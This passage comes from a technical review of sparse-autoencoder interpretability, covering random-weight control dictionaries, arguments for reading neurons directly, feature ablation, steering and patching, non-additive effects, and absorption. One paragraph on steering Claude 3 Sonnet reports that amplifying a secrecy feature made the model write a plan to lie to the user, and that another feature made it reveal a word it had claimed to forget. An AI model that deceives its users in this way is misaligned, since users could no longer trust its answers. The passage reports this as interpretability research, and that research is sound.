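A different control keeps the trained language model and prevents the autoencoder from learning some of its weights. Korznikov and colleagues, whose simulations recovered so few true features, did this with dictionaries of 73,728 features for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. They trained three restricted designs next to ordinary autoencoders, on the same 500 million tokens in the same order:

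- In the frozen decoder, the feature directions are random and never change. The encoder learns when each feature fires.
- In the frozen encoder, each feature's encoder weights are random. Only its threshold and its direction in the decoder can change.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start at random and can turn, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with where they started. The encoder learns freely.

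They applied four tests. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs its input. For the rating, GPT-4o-mini is given a description of a feature and has to tell 50 passages that activate the feature from 50 random ones. The rating is its accuracy. Probing finds the feature that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive sentiment or text in French, from other examples, and measures how accurately a classifier can recognise the concept from that feature.

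In the fourth test, Korznikov and colleagues try to change a single fact. To make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan, for example, they replace some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for a token such as "Tokyo". They then check whether the country changed and whether other facts, such as the language people speak in Paris, stayed the same. The score is the average of these two success rates.

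The paper's summary sets the controls against full training with scores of 0.87 and 0.90 for ratings, 0.69 and 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 for editing. No single control achieved all of these. The 0.69 belongs to the frozen decoder and the 0.73 to the soft-frozen one. The summary does not say which design had a rating of 0.87, but the soft-frozen decoder reached 0.88. These are the other results for BatchTopK autoencoders halfway through the model, with 160 active features:

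| Test | Full training | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing with five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Two of these tests have a baseline of about 0.5. Guessing scores 0.5 on probing, so the frozen decoder achieves 0.19 of the 0.22 that full training gains over guessing. On editing, a change with no effect would also score 0.5, because it would never change the country and would always preserve the rest. The frozen decoder achieves only about a quarter of full training's gain over that baseline. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, even full training scored just 0.51 to 0.53 on editing. One control for Llama explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, so the editing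 results for that layer and for Llama are weak evidence about any design.

The frozen decoder also contains some information from the data. Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions at random, but with the same overall pattern of variation as real activations. When every direction was equally likely, its explained variance was 0.43 instead of 0.57.

Over three runs each, full training scored significantly higher than the controls in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Full training therefore usually helps, but most of a typical score can be reached without a fully learned dictionary, so a score published without a control is hard to interpret.

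### How much a 37-degree turn allows

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to full training, but it is also the least random of the controls. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees. At that limit, a feature's direction is

d = 0.8·r + 0.6·u

where r is its random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to r that training selects. Random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are nearly at right angles to any given true feature, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. If training points u at a true feature, the cosine between d and that feature rises to about 0.6, almost 30 times as much.

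Korznikov and colleagues argue that the design still cannot find true features. They calculate that a given true direction has less than a 1 in 10^315 chance of lying within 37 degrees of any of the 73,728 starting points. This is correct, and it rules out recovery as their simulation defined it, a cosine above 0.8. The directions can still be informative, however, because over a third of each one's squared length can be learned.

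They also tested tighter limits on how far the directions could turn. The editing score was 0.71 with a limit of 26 degrees and 0.68 with 18 degrees. Explained variance fell to 0.73 and then to 0.69, while probing stayed at about 0.64. They conclude that probing and editing scores hardly depend on how far the directions can turn. But a turn of 18 degrees still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a true feature. When the directions started from the same kind of point but could not turn at all, editing dropped to 0.56 and explained variance to 0.43. For editing and explained variance, then, the small turn evidently contains much of what the autoencoder learned. This does not hold for probing, where directions that never moved did slightly better than ones that could.

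More importantly, both decoder controls have a learned encoder. The encoder determines when a feature fires, which is all that a rating measures. The soft-frozen decoder's rating of 0.88 is therefore poor evidence that random features get good ratings. The frozen encoder is the stricter test of that claim, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

Even 30% is high for random weights. Similar texts have similar activation vectors, so the few inputs furthest along a random direction tend to resemble one another, and a high threshold selects just those inputs. Some features in a dictionary of tens of thousands will also match a given concept by chance, which is how Korznikov and colleagues explain the probing results. Their controls included features for words expressing kindness and for the names of sports teams.

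Researchers who defend sparse autoencoders seem not to have published a reply to these experiments. Korznikov and colleagues raise one likely defence, that features may be meaningful in groups even if single ones are not. They answer that people label and change features one at a time, and that controls also did well on probing with five features. Their results still give the defence a little support, because in five of the six comparisons across layers and models, the gap between full training and the best control was wider with five features than with one, though never more than about 0.07.

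### The case for reading neurons directly

Researchers can study neurons without a dictionary, and several groups argued in 2026 that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is the best-known advocate of this view. In 2023 he started the OpenAI project whose automated descriptions fitted few neurons.

In his October essay, Cammarata disputes that superposition caused the classic polysemantic neurons in Inception v1. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he found that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both. Another well-known example was a car detector whose output spreads into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah, who found it in 2019, took this as evidence that the network was storing the car in a combination of unrelated neurons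 for later layers to read out. When Cammarata re-examined it, he found that no later neuron reads that combination.

He also retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but changed the architecture to help deep layers learn. He could easily interpret almost none of the last-layer neurons in the original network, but could interpret 99 to 100% of them in the retrained one. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons caused the mixing, smaller networks should combine more unrelated things. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This is good evidence against superposition in the neurons of one image classifier, but the essay is informal and he calls it a working hypothesis.

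For language models, Cammarata describes neurons that gain new uses during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its uses were unrelated. Counting positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main use and another 7% have two related ones.

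Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides the neurons of each MLP layer into groups, called experts, and uses only a few groups for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass through the model raised the loss by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, this would lower the typical probability of the correct token by about 6%.

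Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on individual neurons and describe them, and tested the descriptions in three ways. A judge that read a description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. A language model also used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the switched-off neuron undid 73% of the damage that this method could have undone at best. Finally, the agents used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

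Researchers outside Goodfire have reached similar conclusions. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that neurons form as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders, and used neurons to trace how a model arrives at an output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judged neurons by what they add to the residual stream and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

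### What changed between 2023 and 2026

These results seem to contradict the blind ratings of 2023, in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, but the studies differ in almost every respect. The 2023 model had one block and 512 neurons for all the text it handled, while the 2026 models have tens of billions of parameters.

The neurons also work differently. A ReLU neuron cannot have a negative activation. Neurons in models such as Qwen calculate two weighted sums of the residual stream, a gate g and a second sum u, and combine them:

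activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g/(1 + e^(−g))

If g is 3, the gate's value is about 2.9, so u = 2 gives an activation of 5.7 and u = −2 gives −5.7. If g is −3, the gate's value is close to 0, and u = 2 gives −0.3. A neuron can therefore have one function when its activation is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative. Cammarata rates the two signs separately, so a neuron with two functions can count as two clean cases.

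The tools have also improved. The rater in 2023 worked from lists of examples, while the agents of 2026 can form a hypothesis about a neuron, write new texts to test it, and trace the neuron's connections to other neurons.

Researchers have also changed what they count as one job. The 2023 ratings covered the whole range of activation strengths, while Goodfire's researchers concentrate on strong activations. Cammarata notes that his percentages depend on this choice, and that a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Tigges and colleagues also group a neuron's activations primarily by their role in the network's computation, and secondarily by the subject of the text.

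Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the token "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote one of the Gospels. The neuron has a single function if judged by its output, but it is still polysemantic for someone who wants to detect texts about hacking.

The 2023 study also had a rater score neurons and learned features from the same model without knowing which was which, a comparison the Goodfire figures lack. The newer results show that neurons are far more readable than people thought, but not whether features from the same models, rated with the same tools, would be more readable still.

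### Objections to the neuron results

Critics have mostly questioned how far these findings extend, rather than arguing that learned features do better. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) pointed out that the sparsity result comes from one model. The post tested 23 models of 270 million to 35 billion parameters and measured how many neurons each must keep per token to limit the increase in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, compared with 7.8% in the model that Tigges and colleagues used. But the number of neurons needed per token grew about twentyfold, because the largest model has many more neurons in total. Even if each neuron is readable, explaining one token may therefore require more neurons as models get larger.

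An average loss can also hide damage concentrated on a few tokens. If all of the damage fell on 1% of tokens, the loss on those tokens would almost quadruple while the average rose by 2.9%. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous critic testingthewaters (2026) argues that results on ordinary text may not cover the cases that matter most, because people wanted interpretability partly to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

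The 95% accuracy should be compared with a control, just as ratings of features should. It measures how well a judge can tell activating text from random text. On a similar test, the soft-frozen autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues scored 88%. The two numbers are not directly comparable because the models and judges differ, but a high score on this kind of test is clearly not hard to get. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline in their study of what neurons compute, but they do not report their headline figures relative to it. The 73% is stronger evidence because it depends on how the neuron affects the model's predictions.

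Other researchers doubt the broader conclusion. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

The debate about neurons does not cover the residual stream, which most of the large dictionaries describe, including those for Claude 3 Sonnet. The dictionaries that Heap's and Korznikov's groups tested against random controls also describe the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition there, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If that is right, researchers may be able to read MLP layers without a dictionary and still need one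 for the residual stream.

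## Changing one feature at a time

Training a sparse autoencoder does not involve the layers after the one it reconstructs, so if changing a feature's strength alters the output in a way that fits the feature's description, this is evidence about the network and not only about the text.

### Ablation, steering and patching

Researchers change features in three main ways, all of which use the same edit. If feature i has strength f_i on some input, and f′_i is the strength they want it to have, they replace the activation vector x with

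x′ = x + (f′_i − f_i)·d_i

and let the model continue from there. In ablation, f′_i is zero. In steering, researchers choose f′_i themselves, often far above the feature's normal range and sometimes below zero. In patching, they take f′_i from a different input. For example, if x is (3, 1) and a feature with direction (0.8, 0.6) has strength 2, ablation gives (1.4, −0.2) and steering to a strength of 10 gives (9.4, 5.8).

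The edit leaves the rest of x unchanged, including the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Templeton and colleagues keep this error because, without it, any change in the output would combine the feature's effect with damage from the imperfect reconstruction.

### Arabic script and apostrophes

Bricken and colleagues used the weights of their one-block model to calculate which tokens the Arabic feature promotes. A small group stood out, mostly Arabic characters and tokens that encode parts of them. The calculation could exaggerate the feature's role, for example if the feature fired only where other features had already made these tokens very unlikely.

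They therefore ablated the feature on real text. In one short passage where it was active on every token, ablation made all the Arabic tokens less likely and a full stop more likely. They also did the reverse, giving the model the numbers from 1 to 10 while holding the feature at its highest observed strength. The model then wrote Arabic script instead of continuing to count.

Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that fires on apostrophes. This mainly lowered the logit of "s", the token that follows the apostrophe in "let's". Other features fire on the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't", so the effect on the output helped show how this feature differs from them.

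### Patching one name for another

Cunningham and colleagues also used patching to find how many features a simple behaviour depends on. In the indirect object identification task, the model is given a sentence in which Alice and Bob went to the store and Alice gave a snack to someone, and it should predict "Bob" as the recipient. They ran the model on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and stored the feature strengths at one layer. They then ran it on the original sentence and set a chosen group of features to their stored strengths at every token. The total change is the single-feature edit above, summed over the group.

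They measured success by the KL divergence between the patched model's predictions and those for the Vanessa sentence. The KL divergence is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. An automated search over 50 examples ordered the features so that each additional one usually brought the predictions closer together.

In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, bringing the model's predictions a given distance from the target took fewer features than PCA directions, and the total edit was smaller. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so having more directions is not enough to explain it. But the sparsest dictionaries could not bring the predictions as close to the target as other dictionaries could, even with many features patched, because they reconstruct the activations less accurately. Some information about the name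 stays in the unreconstructed part, which the patch doesn't change.

The experiment shows that features isolate this behaviour better than PCA directions do. But PCA is a fairly weak baseline, because it picks the directions along which activations vary most. Cunningham and colleagues also patched features in groups, so the result does not show what any single feature does.

### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet

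In the best-known steering experiments, Templeton and colleagues held features in Claude 3 Sonnet at multiples of the highest strength observed on the autoencoder's training data. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature at 10 times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. With a feature for transit infrastructure at 5 times its maximum, it mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. The researchers had based their descriptions on texts where the features were active, but steered on prompts where the features were inactive, so the descriptions could easily have failed to predict the effects.

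When Templeton and colleagues set the code error feature to a high value on correct code, the model reported an error that did not exist. When they set it to a large negative value on code with a bug, the model predicted the output that the code would have produced without the bug. A direction that only promoted words about errors would not explain this second result. With a slightly different prompt, the model also rewrote the code correctly, but this result depended on the prompt's details.

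Other features affected honesty. When asked to forget a word, the model normally responds that it has. Setting a feature for internal conflict to twice its maximum made it reveal the word and write that it could not forget. When a feature for secrecy was set to 5 times its maximum, the model wrote out a plan to lie to the user. Templeton and colleagues picked these features, so the demonstrations do not show how many of the millions in the dictionary would steer the model as their descriptions suggest. They also do not show how steering compares with simpler methods, such as prompting.

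They also used ablation to find the features behind a particular answer. For a prompt to be completed with the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, they measured how much each feature raised the logit of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt. On this prompt and one other, the correlation between a feature's activation and its ablation effect was just 0.12.

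Ablation requires a separate run of the model for every feature. Attribution takes less computation. It estimates the effect of an ablation by multiplying a feature's strength by the rate at which the output changes along the feature's direction. These estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the ablation effects. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) also found that estimates based on these rates of change correctly predict whether an ablation raises or lowers the output far more often than estimates based on probes.

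### One feature at several strengths

A researcher who steers a feature at one strength may miss what it does at others. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) therefore steered features at a range of strengths in three small open models, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They added c·d_i to the residual stream at every token, however active the feature already was. In the Qwen model, the activation vectors had an average length of about 1,577, so c = 500 is a large edit.

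One Qwen feature fires on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about itself contained a disclaimer of this kind. Disclaimers became rarer whether c was lowered or raised, falling to 3% at c = −1,000, 34% at +500 and 0% at +1,000. If this description of the feature were complete, raising c should not have reduced them. At +500 the model often wrote like a contemplative philosopher, but only 12 of the 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

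Gemma gave a cleaner example. Lowering a similar feature cut the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97% to 61%, and every answer was now written as a collective "we". About 89% of these answers were free of heavy repetition. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 features in Qwen and found no other coherent switch. They attribute this to Qwen's text breaking down before steering is strong enough to change its style, so the screen does not show how common such switches are. The examples show that a description based on the text that activates a feature can be accurate and still fail to predict what steering does.

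### Moving the output along an unused direction

A direction can change the output even if the network does not normally use it. Suppose one neuron is 1 on some inputs and −1 on others, but later layers ignore it. A second neuron is always 0, but later layers would respond if it changed. We take one input with activations (1, 0) and another with (−1, 0), and patch the second by replacing its component along the direction (0.71, 0.71) with the first's. This component is 0.71 for the first input and −0.71 for the second, so the patch adds 1.41 times the direction, or (1, 1), and the result is (0, 1). The output changes because the second neuron is now active, although this neuron carries no information on real inputs.

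According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can succeed through a dormant pathway like this one, but Wu and colleagues disputed how common the problem is in practice. Training would not push a sparse autoencoder to learn exactly this direction, because the second neuron never varies. The problem could still arise if that neuron varied a little for some other reason.

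Comparing a feature with random directions helps to show whether an effect is specific to that feature. At the strengths Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used, random directions also changed the topic of the model's answers and made its vocabulary more repetitive. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, dictionaries whose directions could turn only slightly from random starting points were about as good for editing facts as fully trained ones. A change in the output is therefore weak evidence for a feature unless it is more specific than the change produced by a random direction of the same length.

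The size of the edit also matters. Templeton and colleagues usually had to push features beyond their observed range to get interesting results, and at around 100 times the observed maximum the model typically repeated one token indefinitely. They suspected that they needed large values because a feature normally fires together with several related ones, and they were changing only one. If so, ordinary text would not produce the edited vector. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, which makes it less clear how well the results reflect the network's normal computation.

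One way around this is to leave the activations unedited. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) used the weights of a small transformer that plays legal moves in the board game Othello to calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones. They kept the attention pattern fixed in attention layers, and in MLP layers they fixed the part of the calculation that depends on the whole input. Their method therefore shows how much each feature contributed on a given input, but it does not predict how the model would respond if a feature changed.

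### Effects that do not add up

Removing a single feature can have little effect even if the network relies on what that feature represents. Suppose two features with the overlapping directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are both active at strength 1, so the activation vector is (1.8, 0.6). Later layers read only the first number, r. The table shows two ways they might use it.

| Features removed | r | 1 − ReLU(1 − r) | ReLU(r − 1) |
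|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| The first | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| The second | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column shows an output capped at 1. Removing the first feature lowers it by 0.2 and removing the second doesn't change it, but removing both lowers it by 1. The last column shows an output that needs both features. Removing either one lowers it by 0.8, so the separate effects add up to 1.6, twice the effect of removing both.

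Language models often seem to behave like the third column. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that models adopt, ablating one feature rarely changed the behaviour connected with it. This may be because several features share the same information, or because the model can find the information again at a different token. Image models may be similar. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), ablating any one of eight selected features never changed which aircraft a classifier recognised, and lowered the logit of the correct class by only about 0.1 on average.

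Removing a group of features can have a much larger effect than removing one. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports experiments that removed groups of features a model seemed to use to learn a task from examples in its prompt. Removing nine such features cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. Removing the selected groups lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder design.

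Later layers can also compensate for a missing component, an effect researchers call self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a way to find the backups by removing the main components first and then looking for others that have become important. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues for continuously varying how much is removed, because a single deletion cannot show whether a backup switches on or always responds in proportion to its input.

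Other results look more like the last column of the table. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that, in a model trained on gene activity in cells, removing two features from the same biological pathway had a smaller effect than the sum of the single removals. This was true for all 20 such pairs, with a median ratio of 0.74, so there is no general rule for correcting the results of single ablations.

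### Measuring joint effects

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how close the effects of features are to additive in three language models. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one token and removed random subsets, keeping each feature with a probability of one half. They fitted a formula that adds a fixed amount to the output for each feature kept, and tested it on subsets they had not used for fitting. Their main measure is the share of the variation in the output that the best such formula leaves unexplained.

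Additive formulas predicted outputs well, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual outputs over 18 combinations of model and task. Adding a term for every pair of features raised it to 0.996. In Mistral-7B, on a test of whether verbs agree with their subjects, the additive formula typically left 2% of the variation unexplained. When Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 feature contributions with random mixtures of them that had the same total, the formula left 12% unexplained. The features did better than such mixtures in all 18 combinations. This is good evidence for the features, because any 16 directions that span the same space could reproduce the same activations.

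These results do not show that single ablations are reliable. Each amount in the formula is an average over cases where about half of the other features are missing. In the third column of the table, the second feature's amount would be 0.4, even though removing it from the intact network does nothing. The additive formula would leave 24% of the variation in that column unexplained. Ma and colleagues also left all other features and tokens in place, so backups outside the 16 could still compensate.

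The effects of steering directions were much less additive. Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 published directions to Llama 3.1 8B and measured its overall response to 1,400 exam questions. The additive formula left 64% of the variation unexplained, and including terms for pairs of directions reduced that to 39%. Someone who tested each direction alone would often have been wrong about which combination worked best.

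Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a different kind of joint effect. In Qwen, they lowered three features related to philosophy, disclaimers and wonder, each by c = −500. In 7 of 72 answers, the model kept the structure of a recipe or a set of instructions but filled it with meaningless codes. Lowering only the philosophy feature by the same amount left recipes and instructions intact, but the total edit was then only about half as large. When the edits were of similar size, lowering the philosophy feature alone produced such codes in 1 of 90 answers, and random directions produced them in 6 of 2,400. Lowering five other sets of three features damaged the text in other ways but never produced the codes in 360 answers. The effect depends on more than the size of the edit, but the contrast with a single feature is based on few cases.

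### Features that rebuild one dominant direction

Ablation can also make a feature look more important than it is. In many language models, a few activations are far larger than the rest on certain tokens, so most of the variation in a layer can lie along one direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) showed that this distorts rankings of features by their ablation effects.

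An autoencoder can represent the dominant direction in many ways. Suppose the direction is (1, 0) and the activation vector is (10, 0). One feature with direction (1, 0) and strength 10 would reproduce the vector. Two features with directions (0.2, 0.98) and (0.2, −0.98), both at strength 25, would also reproduce it, because their second numbers cancel. Removing both features leaves (0, 0), a squared error of 100. Removing only one leaves (5, 24.5) or (5, −24.5) and raises the squared error to about 625, because nothing cancels the remaining feature's second number.

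Delisle and Tan trained TopK autoencoders on ten language models, several times each from different random starting points. They ranked the features by how much ablating each one raised the model's loss, and counted a feature as matched if another run had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 features had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random, so the features that seemed most important to that model were mostly products of a particular training run. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variation, 87% and 92% of the top 50 had a match.

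To find out where the damage came from, Delisle and Tan split each feature's contribution into a part along the dominant direction and a part at right angles to it. These are the increases in loss for the top 50 features in Qwen 2.5 7B:

| What they removed | Sum of 50 single removals | All 50 removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Whole contribution | 5.50 | 5.65 |
| Part along the dominant direction | 0.28 | 4.43 |
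| Part at right angles to it | 5.07 | 1.98 |

The totals in the first row are almost equal, but the damage came from different sources. When Delisle and Tan removed one feature at a time, nearly all of it came from the parts that had stopped cancelling. When they removed all 50 together, most of it came from losing the dominant direction, which the group had represented.

TopK allows this because it limits the number of active features but not their strengths. The L1 penalty discourages it, since the two strengths in the example add up to 50, while the single feature has a strength of only 10. Adding a penalty of this kind to the GPT-2 autoencoders raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 6% to 95%. Subtracting the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models.

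Researchers using an existing dictionary can leave out features that partly align with the dominant direction when they rank the rest. Delisle and Tan tested whether this helps with editing by patching five of the top 50 features. They tried to switch the model between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed, but not when another noun did. Success rose from 0% to 32% in Pythia-1.4B, but only to 9% in GPT-2 and 4% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The corrected rankings were far more repeatable, but the selected features still usually failed to produce the intended change in these models.

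### Choosing which features to change together

Changing one feature, and comparing the effect with that of same-sized changes in random directions, can show that the output responds to that feature's direction at the strength and on the inputs tested. Researchers have to remove features in groups to learn whether the network needs the feature and how much of an output it accounts for, because both depend on how well other features can substitute for it.

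Researchers cannot test every group of features. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet have an average of just under 300 active features per token, and 300 features make 44,850 pairs. The formula with pairs that Ma and colleagues fitted for 16 features has 137 coefficients, and for 300 features it would have 45,151. Researchers therefore have to choose in advance which features might work together, using their descriptions, their directions or estimates such as attribution. If the group leaves out a backup, removing the group can still have little effect, and the result will look the same as if the network did not use those features.

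## Properties of the whole set of features

A researcher can rate, ablate and steer with a feature without learning whether another feature duplicates it or whether the dictionary is missing something the network represents. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that monosemanticity is a property of one feature, while completeness and freedom from duplicates are properties of the set.

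### Five criteria for a dictionary

Zhang and Wang start from what people do with a dictionary, which is to explain an output by crediting certain features for it. Such explanations work best if features and concepts match one to one and a person can read the result. This leads to five criteria:

- No duplicates: no two features stand for the same concept.
- Completeness: every concept that the layer represents has a feature.
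- Monosemanticity: no feature stands for several unrelated concepts.
- No dead features: every feature stands for something.
- Sparsity: few features are active on any one input, because nobody can follow an explanation with a thousand terms.

The choice of k puts these criteria in conflict. If k is smaller than the number of concepts, some concepts have no feature or share one. If k is larger, the extra features must be dead or duplicates. Nobody knows the right k for a real model, so some failures are likely whatever k is chosen.

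### Dominant features

An average rating weights every feature equally, but a few features account for much of the activity. Zhang and Wang define a feature's dominance on an input as its share of the total strength, f_i/(f_1 + f_2 + … + f_k), and average this over many inputs. If three features are active with strengths 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 60%, 30% and 10%. In dictionaries of about 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequent features made up a median of 7.8% of the total strength on an input, and in some dictionaries more than 30%. If all the features in a dictionary of 65,536 had equal shares, ten of them would make up 0.015%.

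Sparser dictionaries were usually more concentrated. This may be partly arithmetic, since a feature's share rises when fewer others are active.

Zhang and Wang tested whether dominant features are as readable as the rest, using a sample of more than 28,000 features from over 600 autoencoders. They gave a language model each feature's description and three texts, one that activated the feature weakly, one moderately and one strongly. The model had to rank the texts by how strongly they activated the feature, and guessing would give the right order one time in six. The ranking was correct 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the others. It was correct less often for the dominant features in about 65% of the autoencoders, and on average the gap remained when Zhang and Wang compared features that fire equally often.

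The 2.3-point gap is small, but it varies with the autoencoder's design. In BatchTopK autoencoders, accuracy was 61.5% in the most dominant quarter and 69.9% in the least dominant. Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders had no significant gap, possibly because the ones tested had many active features.

Zhang and Wang describe the dominant features as the ones that contribute most to the model's computation. But dominance measures only a feature's strength, which was a poor guide to ablation effects in Claude 3 Sonnet. Dominant features account for much of the reconstruction but may have little influence on the output.

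### Duplicates that fire in different places

Dominant features also have more near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if the cosine between their decoder directions was at least 0.7. In the median dictionary, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

They compared decoder directions because training already discourages duplicate encoders. Two features with the same encoder weights always fire together, so merging them would lower the sparsity penalty. But two features with the same decoder direction can fire on different inputs, in which case merging them would not lower the penalty. Zhang and Wang call this arrangement sharding.

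For example, in a dictionary of 65,536 features for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. In a sample of text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. Zhang and Wang then added equal amounts of each direction to 18 prompts on which neither feature was active. Both directions raised the logit of the token "aim", the first by an average of 0.56 and the second by 0.61.

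Two features can write nearly the same thing even when each has a clear description and a consistent steering effect. Only comparing the two features shows this overlap. Someone who ablated just the first feature to remove that content would leave it in place wherever the second one fires.

### A feature for S that misses "short"

Feature absorption, which caused the female-words feature to miss "Lily", also involves a pair of features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *A is for Absorption* and traced one case in detail. They had Gemma 2 2B name the first letters of words, a task where the right answer is known for every token.

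In a dictionary of about 16,000 features for an early layer, one feature fires on words that start with S (F1 score 0.81), but not on "short". The model can spell this word, and a linear probe trained on labelled examples detects the S in the model's activations. Another feature fires on "short" and variants such as "SHORT".

The "short" feature carries the missing letter. Its direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the S feature's cosine. But it fires about five times as strongly as the S feature, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the residual stream. Ablating it on "short" lowered the logit of S, relative to the average of the other letters, by more than 6, and according to Shi and colleagues no other feature had an effect above 0.5. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from the feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

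As with "Lily", both features look clean when examined alone, and the gap appears only if someone checks "short" itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn that an inactive feature does not necessarily mean the information is absent.

### Why the sparsity penalty rewards absorption

Let w_1 be the direction for "starts with S" and w_2 the direction for "short". They have length 1 and are at right angles, and both true features have strength 1 whenever they are active. Other S words then have the activation vector w_1, and "short" has w_1 + w_2. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of dictionaries in which a number δ between 0 and 1 sets the amount of absorption:

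| | Encoder weights | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| S feature | w_1 − δw_2 | w_1 |
| "short" feature | w_2 | w_2 + δw_1 |

On other S words, the strengths are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is w_1. On "short", the strengths are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)·w_1 + (w_2 + δw_1) = w_1 + w_2

The squared error is zero for every δ, but the total strength on "short" is 2 − δ. The penalty is therefore lowest at δ = 1, where the S feature is inactive on "short" and the other feature's direction includes the S.

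The proof allows the second decoder direction to become longer than 1, which makes the penalty on its strength too small. Keeping the length at 1, as Bricken and colleagues do, would not change the conclusion. The total strength on "short" would be (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simulation with four true features at right angles to each other in 50 dimensions. One was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one of the rare features occurred only together with the common one, the autoencoder absorbed the common feature into the rare one. The space had ample room for all four features, so absorption does not require superposition.

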